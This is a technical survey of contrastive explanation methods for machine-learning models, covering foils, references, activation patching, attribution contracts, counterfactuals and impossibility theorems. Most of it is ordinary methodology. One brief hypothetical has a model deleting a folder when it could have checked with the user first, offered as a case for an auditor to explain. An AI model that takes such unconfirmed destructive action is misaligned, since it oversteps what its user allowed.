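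A broad foil combines the answers for the specific foils it contains. To ask why the filter blocked the message rather than doing anything else, we can attribute $\log\,[p_{\text{block}} / (p_{\text{review}} + p_{\text{allow}})]$. The scores are then 2.5 for technical terms and 1.5 for quantities. With these logits, each score is exactly halfway between the scores for the two specific foils; in general, the more probable foil counts for more. These scores answer neither specific question, which supports the earlier point that "rather than not" is too broad a foil to help much.

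Explanations of a softmax probability contain a similar mixture. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) re-examined a proposal to calculate the gradients for image explanations from the softmax output instead of the logit, so that they show what favours one class over the others. The reviewers corrected parts of the method and then also got good results with newer architectures. Using the softmax output is an easy change to existing software and doesn't require naming a foil, but the model's probabilities then determine how much each alternative counts.

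### From image classifiers to text

Researchers first noticed the problem when explaining image classifiers. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes a model's output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. For a picture of a zebra and an elephant, LRP produced the same map for both labels, highlighting both animals. A contrastive version highlighted only the animal that matched the label. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) aimed to turn maps that answer "Why P?" into maps that answer "Why P, rather than Q?", without altering the image.

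Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, brought the idea to text classifiers. They draw on Lipton for the contrast and on Woodward for the use of interventions. Their method works on the last layer of a neural network, where the model has turned a text into a vector $h$. The logit for each label is the dot product of $h$ with a vector of weights for that label. To compare the fact with the foil, they subtract the two vectors of weights:

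$$u = w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}$$

The dot product of $u$ and $h$ is the logit difference. Projecting $h$ onto $u$ keeps only the part of $h$ that separates the two labels and discards the part that supports both equally.

They then remove something from the input or from $h$, such as a word or a concept, and measure how far the fact's share of the probability falls:

$$\delta = \frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}} + p_{\text{foil}}} - \frac{q_{\text{fact}}}{q_{\text{fact}} + q_{\text{foil}}}$$

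Here $p$ stands for the probabilities before the removal and $q$ for those after it. The other labels drop out.

One experiment used a model that classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Such models tend to predict that the first sentence implies the second if the first contains all of the second's content words. When Jacovi and colleagues removed the information about shared words, $\delta$ was 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil, but only 0.006 with "contradiction". The model was therefore using shared words almost entirely to distinguish implication from "neutral".

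Their other experiment is closer to a safety audit. A model predicted people's professions from short biographies. In the data, 9 per cent of the paralegals and 62 per cent of the attorneys were men. For biographies that the model labelled "paralegal", removing information about gender gave a $\delta$ of 0.804 with "attorney" as the foil. They also hid names and pronouns, which lowered the share of "paralegal" by about 10.5 percentage points against "attorney" and by about 0.02 points against "composer". An auditor who chose "composer" as the foil would have found almost no sign that the model relied on names and pronouns.

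The method has two limits that matter to an auditor. It removes only the information about a concept that a linear function can detect in the last layer, so if nothing changes, the model may still have used the concept in an earlier layer or in another form. It also compares the fact with only one foil at a time, although Jacovi and colleagues suggest that future work could use several at once.

### Why the model chose one word rather than another

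Language models have so many possible outputs that an explanation of one word on its own tends to be uninformative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early language model, continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". A contrastive explanation shows that "dog" makes "barking" more likely relative to "crying", and that "stop" makes it more likely relative to "walking", because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

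Yin and Neubig made contrastive versions of three existing methods. The simplest replaces one input token's embedding, the vector that represents it, with zeros and measures the effect. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the model's output for token $y$ given the input $x$, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$, the score is

$$S_i = \bigl[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\bigr] - \bigl[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\bigr]$$

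where $y_t$ is the token the model chose and $y_f$ is the foil. This is simply one attribution minus another, and the zeros serve as the reference. Gradient × input, which approximates the same effect without running the model again for each token, also subtracts in this way. Gradient norm, the third method, does not. It adds up the absolute sizes of the gradient's components, and the size of a difference is not the difference between two sizes.

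To test the explanations, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the correct word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the plural "teenagers" makes "themselves" correct and "herself" wrong, so a good explanation should highlight the clue "teenagers". Yin and Neubig wrote rules to find the clue in 12 kinds of sentence pair, and measured how high each explanation ranked it. Their measure, the *mean reciprocal rank*, is 1 if the clue always comes first and 1/2 if it always comes second.

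On average, contrastive explanations did better than ordinary ones for both GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. For pronouns that must match a person's gender, the contrast raised the score of the zeroing method on GPT-2 from 0.76 to 0.96. But the contrast sometimes lowered scores. For sentences like "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where "this" rules out "mice", gradient × input scored 0.98 on GPT-2 without the contrast and 0.51 with it.

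In those sentences, the deciding word comes immediately before the prediction, where ordinary gradient × input tends to put its highest score. The method may therefore succeed there more because of the word's position than because of its grammatical role. Yin and Neubig's finding that the advantage of contrastive explanations usually grew with the distance between the two words fits this reading. But their test assumes that the model uses the same evidence a grammarian would. If the model used other evidence to predict the right word, a faithful explanation would get a low score.

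Yin and Neubig's work also suggests that people may not have to consider thousands of foils separately, because an explanation against one foil may serve for a whole group. They generated explanations of common words against each of 10,000 foils, then grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. When the chosen word was "he", one group consisted of female pronouns such as "she", "her" and "herself". When it was "black", colours formed one group and words such as "Asian" and "Italian" formed another.

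### Paired prompts

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models often pair a contrast between outputs with a contrast between inputs. In *activation patching*, they run a model on two prompts, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. Suppose the first prompt asks for the city with the Eiffel Tower and the second for the city with the Colosseum. If copying one component's state from the first run into the second makes the model favour "Paris" over "Rome", that component carries information that distinguishes the two answers. In Woodward's terms, copying the state is an intervention on the component.

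A common measure is the difference between the logits for the two answers, $LD$, on a scale set by the unaltered runs:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{second}}}{LD_{\text{first}} - LD_{\text{second}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patched model behaves as it did on the second prompt, and 1 means it behaves as it did on the first. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses a variant of this scale for sentences with two names, where the second prompt makes the other name correct. For the same task, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers a measure based on the logit difference to counting how often the prediction flips.

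Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference, partly because it can reveal components that work against the right answer. They prefer the second prompt to be an ordinary sentence rather than one made by adding noise, because the model then keeps behaving normally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that different second prompts give different information and advise researchers to try several. They add that copying from the first run into the second tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether the model needs that component.

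A good pair of prompts specifies both the reference and the foil, because the second prompt is an actual input for which the foil is the right answer. But such pairs are easiest to write for short, artificial tasks. In real use, a model may make a mistake thousands of words into a conversation, and there may be no obvious second conversation in which the foil would have been correct.

### Tracing real mistakes to one token

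Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested whether logit differences could explain mistakes on four standard benchmarks without a second prompt. They collected failures from two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and looked for the first token that made each answer go wrong. Four language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed.

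They then looked for a foil, usually among the model's ten most probable alternatives at that point. If none worked, they tried a larger model's top ten, and finally chose one by hand. Replacing the wrong token with the foil had to lead to a correct answer. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1, so that the model clearly favoured the wrong token. Most failures did not yield a usable pair.

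| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures | Usable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

The main obstacle was finding a foil that led to a correct answer. Tan and colleagues could not find one for about two-thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2 and over a third on the other two. They also excluded 43.3 per cent of the EvalPlus failures because they couldn't identify the first wrong token. It is unclear how many cases the percentages stand for. An appendix mentions 21 usable cases from IFEval, but 20.8 per cent of 265 would be about 55.

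For each usable pair, Tan and colleagues divided the logit difference among the input tokens with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. In one case, the user asked for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare without any commas. The smaller model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it did so only in the 4-billion-parameter model.

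On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, Tan and colleagues judged that the scores for input tokens were enough to show what had gone wrong in most of the usable cases. Usually the model had given too little weight to relevant words. They explained some further cases by tracing the scores through the network's layers, but many of the mistakes in mathematics remained unexplained. For example, after working out that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4, the model wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The scores did not show how the calculation had failed, and Tan and colleagues think finding out might require tracing individual neurons.

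These judgements depend on people reading the scores. Before discussing the categories, two annotators agreed in 71 per cent of IFEval cases, 50 per cent of MATH cases and 47 per cent of EvalPlus cases on whether the scores explained a failure. After the discussion, they agreed in 88 per cent of EvalPlus cases. Tan and colleagues report no second measurement for the other benchmarks. A test that did not rely on such judgements gave better support. In 60 failures, hiding the highest-scoring tokens one after another always stopped the model from choosing the wrong token, after 1.7 tokens on average. With ordinary gradients, it took 3.7 tokens on average and failed in a few cases. This shows that the highlighted tokens mattered to the mistake, but not that hiding them would have produced the foil.

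Fixing the pair of tokens also lets researchers compare models. On the IFEval failures, the larger models mostly shifted towards the foil, and words in the instructions counted more heavily against the mistake. Some shift was to be expected, though, because Tan and colleagues had chosen cases that the smaller model got wrong.

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues test how much the choice of foil matters. For each of 12 failures, they made three more pairs with other plausible tokens. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens that contributed most to the mistake were the same as with the original pair. Changing the foil did change the main reason in the content filter example, but the two foils there were very different outcomes, whereas plausible next tokens may have much in common, like the members of Yin and Neubig's groups. Twelve cases are too few to settle how often the choice matters, and even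 with an overlap of about three-quarters, an important word could drop out.

### The Attribution Contract

Language models raise another problem because each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". The earlier words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", but the English word "black" accounts for its meaning. Either could receive the highest attribution score, depending on the question being asked.

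Nguyen proposes that every attribution for such a model should come with a "contract" that specifies five choices, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- the *score*, which is the quantity the attribution divides up, such as a logit or a log-probability;
- the *conditioning*, which is whatever stays fixed during the calculation;
- the *output* being explained, such as one token or a whole answer;
- the *process* by which the model generates text, such as one token after another;
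- the *eligible features*, which are the parts of the input that can receive a score.

To show that these choices matter, Nguyen gave the OLMoE model 120 factual questions and used Integrated Gradients to attribute each token of its short answers to earlier tokens. When every earlier token was eligible, 29 per cent of the total attribution went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25 per cent to the question, 10 per cent to the system prompt (which contains general instructions), and 36 per cent to tokens that only mark the structure of the conversation.

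Nguyen calls it the *self-attribution fallacy* to conclude from these figures that the question mattered less than what the model had already written. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document, and most of the attribution goes to the preceding words of the summary. These scores reflect what helped to predict the next token, given those words. They don't show that the document played no part in the invention. To examine the document's part, Nguyen would keep the earlier words of the summary fixed and divide the score among the words of the document only.

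When Nguyen did this for the 120 questions, the ranking of the prompt's tokens changed too, and on average only 56 per cent of the top five stayed the same. The reference has the same earlier answer tokens as the actual input, so those tokens score 0.

Holding the earlier tokens fixed leaves out any influence that the prompt had through them. The English sentence helped to produce "Le chien est", which helped to produce "noir". Leaving out this influence is like changing only the income figure on a loan application, when an actual pay rise could change other entries too. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, include indirect influence by measuring how each generated token depends on the prompt and on all earlier tokens, then tracing those dependencies back to the prompt. They report average improvements of up to 40 per cent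 in how faithful the attributions are to the model.

Nguyen also compared scores for a token's logit with scores for its log-probability. The two rankings of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of only 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order. With a named foil, the choice between logit and log-probability no longer affects the scores, because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, and Integrated Gradients is linear. Nguyen's experiments concern single tokens, so they do not test this advantage.

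The exact percentages deserve some caution because the scores often failed to add up to the difference they were meant to divide. In a test on 60 questions with 200 steps along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, the median discrepancy was 47 per cent. This happens because OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the choice of subnetworks can change abruptly along the path. The rankings were still informative, because deleting tokens in order of their scores beat random orders for 91 per cent of the answer tokens.

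A contract could still omit both of the contrasts discussed so far. Its five items do not include a reference, although Nguyen's test used a reference made of zeros. A foil can be included under the score, where Nguyen places Yin and Neubig's work, but a contract with a single logit as its score is complete without a foil. Nguyen also leaves users to decide which contract suits their purpose.

### Foils for long answers and series of actions

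A single token is often a poor foil for a whole answer. Suppose a model refuses a request in an answer that begins with "I", and someone asks why it refused rather than complied. Contrasting "I" with "Sure" would explain only the first word, since either word can begin an answer that refuses or one that complies.

One alternative is to compare two complete answers. The log-probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the difference from another answer $y'$ is

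$$\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \sum_t \log p(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Words that the two answers share at the beginning cancel. At the first token where they differ, the log-probabilities can be replaced with logits as before. After that, the model is responding to two different texts, so the sums in the softmax formula no longer cancel and one has to use log-probabilities throughout. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, so part of the difference may reflect length rather than content.

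Even then, the foil is one particular wording. A model can comply with a request in many ways, and people who ask why it refused usually have that whole contrast class in mind rather than one exact text. One could sample several compliant answers and see whether the attributions agree, much as Merrick and Taly check how widely scores vary across references.

The foil is even harder to specify for models that act, for example by searching files or sending messages. Tan and colleagues defined the mistake as the first token that committed the model to a hopeless course of action, such as the start of a wrong tool's name. This worked for only 17.0 per cent of the GAIA2 failures, whose inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens. They suggest contrasting phrases or steps instead, because some failures build up over several steps and have no single wrong token.

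A contrast between steps also requires someone to decide where the alternative begins. Suppose a model deletes a folder, and an auditor asks why it did that instead of checking with the user first. The alternative might differ only in the final command, or it might start from an earlier plan that included checking. If it starts at the plan, the explanation may lie in how the model read the user's instructions. If it starts at the command, both courses of action share the same plan, so the plan can't explain the difference between them.

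## The case against relying on attributions, even with a stated contrast

Once a report states the reference and the foil, readers know which question an attribution answers. Some critics think it would be simpler to drop the scores and just say what would have had to be different for the foil to occur. Others argue that attributions rarely answer the questions auditors need answered, even when the contrast is stated.

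### The nearest input with another outcome

The best-known alternative to an attribution is a counterfactual explanation, such as the statement that the bank would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been higher. According to White and d'Avila Garcez, most methods for generating these explanations search for the nearest input that gets a different outcome:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{cost}(\delta; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{class}(f(x+\delta)) \neq \text{class}(f(x))$$

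Here $\delta$ is the change to the input $x$, and the cost measures its size. Many methods also require that the person can make the change, that it involves few features, or that the new input resembles real data.

This kind of explanation suits an audit in some ways. It includes the foil and an input that produces it, so an auditor can check it by running the model once. Nobody has to choose a value function or decide how to divide an effect that two features produce only together.

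However, someone still has to choose which change to report. The loan applicant could reach the threshold by changing any one of her three features. To compare these changes, suppose the standard deviations in the bank's data are 20 thousand for income, 10 points for the debt ratio and 4 years for credit history.

| Change | New value | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Income up 14 thousand | 44 thousand | 0.70 |
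| Debt ratio down 17.5 points | 27.5 per cent | 1.75 |
| Credit history up 2.33 years | 4.33 years | 0.58 |

If distance is the sum of the changes in standard deviations, the nearest approved application differs only in having a longer credit history. If it is the straight-line distance, the nearest one combines smaller changes: about 5.4 thousand more income, 1.1 points less debt and 1.3 more years of history. If the bank adds up the changes but rules out a longer credit history because the applicant can't get one quickly, the nearest approved application has a higher income. A counterfactual therefore depends on a distance measure, much as a Shapley value depends on a reference. An applicant who receives only the changed application can't tell which measure the bank used.

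The bank could give her several counterfactuals, which would help her choose what to do. An auditor has a further problem, because a counterfactual shows that one change would have been enough but does not rule out others. Even if the nearest approved application differs only in income, changing the applicant's sex might also have reversed the decision. Wachter and co-authors designed counterfactual explanations mainly for people affected by decisions, and did not intend them to approximate the model's algorithm.

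### Foil trees and pertinent negatives

A counterfactual gives one changed input, whereas a *foil tree* gives a rule for obtaining a particular foil. Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, build it from a decision tree, a model that classifies a case through a series of questions about its features. The method works as follows:

1. Collect or generate inputs, record the model's output for each, and give more weight to those that resemble the actual input.
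2. Train a decision tree on them to distinguish the foil from every other outcome.
3. Find the end point of the tree that contains the actual input, and the nearest end point that predicts the foil.
4. Report the conditions that lead to the foil's end point but not to the actual input's.

The content filter described earlier might block a message rather than send it for review because the message asks for quantities. Technical terms lead to both outcomes, so a suitable decision tree would not mention them.

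In tests on three small data sets with four kinds of model each, the explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average. The trees agreed well with the models, with an average F1 score of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). But a short rule can be a poor one, because the tree's nearest end point may cover only a few cases or classify them badly. For three of the four diabetes models, the trees sometimes found no difference between fact and foil. Van der Waa and colleagues always used the second most likely outcome as the foil, which they admit may not be the one the user has in mind. They did not test the explanations on people in this study.

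Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed another method in 2018, based on *pertinent negatives*, which are things missing from an input that would have changed the outcome if present. A handwritten 3, for example, lacks the strokes on the left that would make it an 8. This is a practical answer to the many absences problem, because an absence counts only if filling it would change the model's output. But as van der Waa and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a minimal change that would lead to *any* other class, so the person asking does not choose the foil.

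### Minimal sets of features

Logic-based explanations address the auditor's problem with counterfactuals because they take every possible change into account. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use two kinds. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of features that guarantees the outcome, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation*, in their narrower sense of the term, is a minimal set of features that can change the outcome while the others stay the same. In symbols, a set $Y$ can change the outcome if

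$$\exists x':\ x'_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \notin Y, \quad \text{and} \quad \text{class}(x') \neq \text{class}(x)$$

and it is minimal if no smaller part of it can do so.

The loan applicant could get approval by changing her income, her debt ratio or her credit history, so each of these is a contrastive explanation by itself. Only all three together guarantee the denial, because the outcome could change if any of them varied. In general, an abductive explanation has to include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. The same features are relevant if the definition uses contrastive explanations instead.

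This approach needs no distance measure, and it lists all the alternatives instead of choosing one. If an applicant's sex is irrelevant in this sense, nobody would need to change it to reverse her decision. An auditor wants this sort of guarantee, although it applies only to her application. However, the sets do not show how far a feature would have to change, their foil is "any other outcome", and they are hard to compute for many kinds of model.

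### A silent alarm

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values can mislead people about which features are relevant. One of their examples is a Boolean function with four inputs, where each input and the output is either 0 or 1. We can think of the inputs as an alarm's power switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds if the power is on and exactly one sensor reads 0. In the case to be explained, the power is on, all three sensors read 1 and the alarm is silent.

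The sensor readings guarantee that the alarm stays silent, and changing any one of them would make it sound. The power is irrelevant because switching it off would leave the alarm silent.

To calculate the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva treat all 16 possible inputs as equally likely. The alarm sounds for three of them, so its average output is 3/16. Fixing the power at "on" raises this average to 3/8. If one or two sensors are already fixed at 1, fixing the power raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. If all three are, the average stays at 0. The number of sensors added before the power is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the power's Shapley value is

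$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{3}{16} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4} + 0\right) = \frac{11}{64} \approx 0.17$$

Each sensor has a Shapley value of about −0.12. The only irrelevant feature therefore has the largest score in absolute value.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with this problem exist for any number of features from four upwards. They do not show that such functions are common. They also prove that at least 14 of the about 4.3 billion functions of five features have a related problem, in which a relevant feature scores 0. They describe their bounds as loose, so the real number may be far higher.

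A defender of Shapley values could say that the power's positive score is correct because the alarm is more likely to sound with the power on, so the power worked against the silence. Huang and Marques-Silva reject this reading because switching the power could never have been necessary to make the alarm sound. The two sides define importance differently, since Shapley values compare the output of 0 with an average of 3/16, whereas relevance concerns what it would take to change the output.

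A better reference removes the conflict in this example. If someone asks why the alarm was silent rather than sounding, the references can be the three inputs that make it sound, each with the power on and one sensor reading 0. The power then scores 0 and each sensor scores −1/3 on average, as we would expect from their relevance.

This does not always work. Another of their functions outputs 1 if the first input is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. For the input (0, 0, 1), the output is 0 and only the first feature is relevant. If we again take the three inputs with the other outcome as references, the scores are −17/18, −1/9 and 1/18. The ranking is sensible, but the two irrelevant features still get nonzero scores.

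### Changing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function for these problems, not the Shapley formula. Switching between the two value functions discussed earlier would not help with the alarm, because they agree when the features are independent. Létoffé and colleagues instead propose

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the outcome} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

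For the silent alarm, $v(S)$ is 1 only if $S$ contains all three sensors, so each sensor scores 1/3 and the power scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that, with this value function, a feature scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant. The Boolean counterexamples are therefore an argument against the usual value functions and do not refute Shapley values as such.

The corrected scores also have weaknesses. In the loan model, only fixing all three features guarantees the denial, so each feature scores 1/3 whatever its weight in the bank's formula. If the bank's form did not accept credit histories longer than 4 years, lengthening the applicant's credit history could raise her score only to 0.9, so fixing her income and debt ratio would guarantee the denial. The corrected scores would then be 1/2 for income, 1/2 for debt ratio and 0 for credit history, although neither the formula nor the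 applicant had changed. Because the scores depend on which inputs count as possible, a report would have to state which inputs those are. For a model with a numerical output, it would also have to state how large a change counts as a different outcome.

The corrected scores are also harder to calculate. For some families of logical circuits, efficient algorithms exist for the ordinary scores, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that calculating the corrected ones is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt there is one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a tool, nuSHAP, that estimates the corrected scores. For complex models, nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, such as the training data, to see whether a set of features guarantees the outcome. A feature that is irrelevant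 in the sample may therefore matter for an input outside it.

The same paper compares nuSHAP's ranking of the top five features with SHAP's on 11 data sets. The average overlap, where 1 means identical rankings, ranged from 0.00 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for the iris flower data set, which has only four features. Létoffé and co-authors conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. That conclusion is too strong for the iris data and for another data set with an average of 0.70, but the overlap was below 0.5 on most of the others. The comparison shows that the choice of value function often matters in practice, but it can't show which ranking is more useful, because the two tools define importance differently.

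### The impossibility theorem

A more far-reaching objection concerns what people can infer from attributions even if they know exactly how the attributions were calculated. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how a model behaves near the actual input, for example whether slightly increasing one feature would raise or lower the output.

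Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores satisfy the same sum rule as Shapley values. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

The user uses the attribution to choose between two hypotheses, $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$, about how the output behaves while feature $j$ stays within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value. One hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the other that it falls. *Specificity* is the probability that the user keeps $g^{(0)}$ when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that the user rejects $g^{(0)}$ when $g^{(1)}$ is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis assumed to be true.

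The theorem has two assumptions:

1. The feature can take values beyond the neighbourhood on both sides, and the reference distribution gives some probability to values there.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. For each hypothesis, it includes every function that behaves as the hypothesis requires inside the neighbourhood and is continuous with two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

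Under these assumptions, for every complete and linear method and every way of interpreting its scores,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would have a specificity and a sensitivity of 1/2 each. Using the attribution cannot guarantee a better combination.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income, the applicant earns 30 thousand and the reference is 50 thousand. A complete method has to give income a score of $f(30) - f(50)$. If that score is −1, we know that the output is 1 lower at 30 than at 50. But we can't tell whether the output rises or falls between 29 and 31, because a model could do either and still reach the same output at 50. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both.

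Stating a fixed reference doesn't avoid this result, since the user in the example already knows that the reference is 50. The theorem doesn't apply to a single reference whose value for the feature lies inside the neighbourhood. With a reference of 30.5, the score would be $f(30) - f(30.5)$, which gives information about the model's behaviour near 30. But the bank may deny everyone whose application is that close to hers, so a reference near enough to reveal local behaviour may be useless for explaining why it denied the loan rather than approving it.

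Naming a foil doesn't help either, because the margin between two logits is also a function of the input. The same argument applies to it if the class of possible margins is rich enough.

The theorem concerns how little attribution methods guarantee when they satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once. The theorem does not apply to the bank's linear formula, where a user could calculate a feature's weight by dividing its Shapley value by its distance from the reference. It also does not cover LIME, because LIME's scores need not be complete.

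### How often the inference fails

A worst-case theorem does not show whether attributions usually work. Bilodeau and colleagues first show that they can fail often even in a very simple class of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. For an input of 1 and a suitable reference distribution, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the model's slope in a quarter to a half of cases.

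They then tested neural networks on five tabular and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten networks, took 20 test inputs and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the tests. Changing the reference for Integrated Gradients from zeros to the lowest value of each feature generally improved the results, but they often remained close to chance. On some tabular data, the gradient (the slope of the output at the actual input) and LIME did much better. However, this version of LIME drew its altered copies from near the actual input, so the results do not show that the standard version for tables,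 which compares the input with the whole population, would do as well. On images, every method was close to chance.

People use attributions to predict what changes would do, so it is not enough to reply that an attribution with a distant reference was never meant to answer questions about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Stating the reference does not make that inference valid.

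For questions like these, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs, as an auditor who followed Woodward would do anyway. They also calculate how many runs are enough. Suppose a change in the output has to be at least $\varepsilon$ to matter, the feature can move by up to $\delta$, and the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. Then a test with $n$ randomly chosen inputs never reports an effect that isn't there, and it detects a real one with a probability of at least

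$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a probability of 92 per cent. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. An auditor can therefore test a few suspicious features directly, but not every combination of inputs to a large model. Attributions could still help the auditor decide which features to test, as long as nobody treats a low score as proof that a feature doesn't matter.

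### Disagreement and instability

People who use attributions often find that two methods give different explanations of the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, 84 per cent of whom had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The figure does not show how many of the disagreements would remain if both methods were used to answer the same question.

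Many disagreements between attribution methods might disappear if reports stated what each method compares and how it defines its scores. For example, LIME and SHAP gave the loan applicant's income different scores only because they made different comparisons. The differences between SHAP and nuSHAP also come partly from their definitions. A completed reporting checklist would reveal these differences in comparison and definition.

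*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement is not evidence that either method answers the auditor's question. Simplifying a model would not necessarily make the methods agree either, since LIME and SHAP give different scores even for the bank's linear formula.

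Attributions can also be unstable, changing even when the question stays the same. One cause is sampling error, as in Merrick and Taly's bicycle example, though using more references reduces it. Sarpong and Commey note that a party with an interest in the result can also make attributions misleading.

Adding more references doesn't help when the instability comes from retraining a model whose features are closely related. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, under these conditions, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts one of any two features ahead of the other, and doesn't refer to the sum of the scores. The proof relies on the *Rashomon property*, roughly, that equally good models can rank the same features differently.

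For example, suppose the bank records both annual and monthly income. One version of its model might use only annual income, with a weight of 0.05 per thousand, and another only monthly income, with a weight of 0.6 per thousand. Both versions give every applicant the same score. But if SHAP removes features by intervention and the reference is the average applicant, annual income gets an attribution of −1.0 and monthly income 0 in the first version, and these values are swapped in the second. If retraining replaces one version with the other, a ranking of the features that is faithful to each version has to change. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one version unless it ties the two features.

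Each set of scores is correct for its own version of the model, but an auditor who has approved one version can't assume that retraining will preserve the ranking, even if the bank's decisions stay exactly the same. The two scores add up to −1.0 in both versions, so treating the two records of income as a single feature would make this attribution stable.

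## Whether explicit contrasts help people judge a model

Adding a contrast can make an attribution more precise without necessarily helping the people who read it. Experiments that test whether contrasts help people may measure *accuracy*, which is how often people make the right decision or correctly predict what a model will do, or *reliance*, which is how often they follow a model's advice. Some instead ask people how confident they feel or which explanation they prefer. An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate, so it matters which of these an experiment measured.

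### Guessing the foil behind a bare "why?"

If nobody states the foil, readers have to guess it. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people do this by giving 200 participants 15 short stories about everyday actions, such as Sally opening a window. About a quarter of the participants read a question like "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the questioner meant from three options. The others read the same stories and chose what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

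People's choice of foil correlated more strongly with their views on what could have happened instead (0.82) than with their views on closeness (0.62) or what could happen next (0.58). In one story, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than opening the window. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader is more likely to wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. People therefore seem to work out the foil partly from the outcome.

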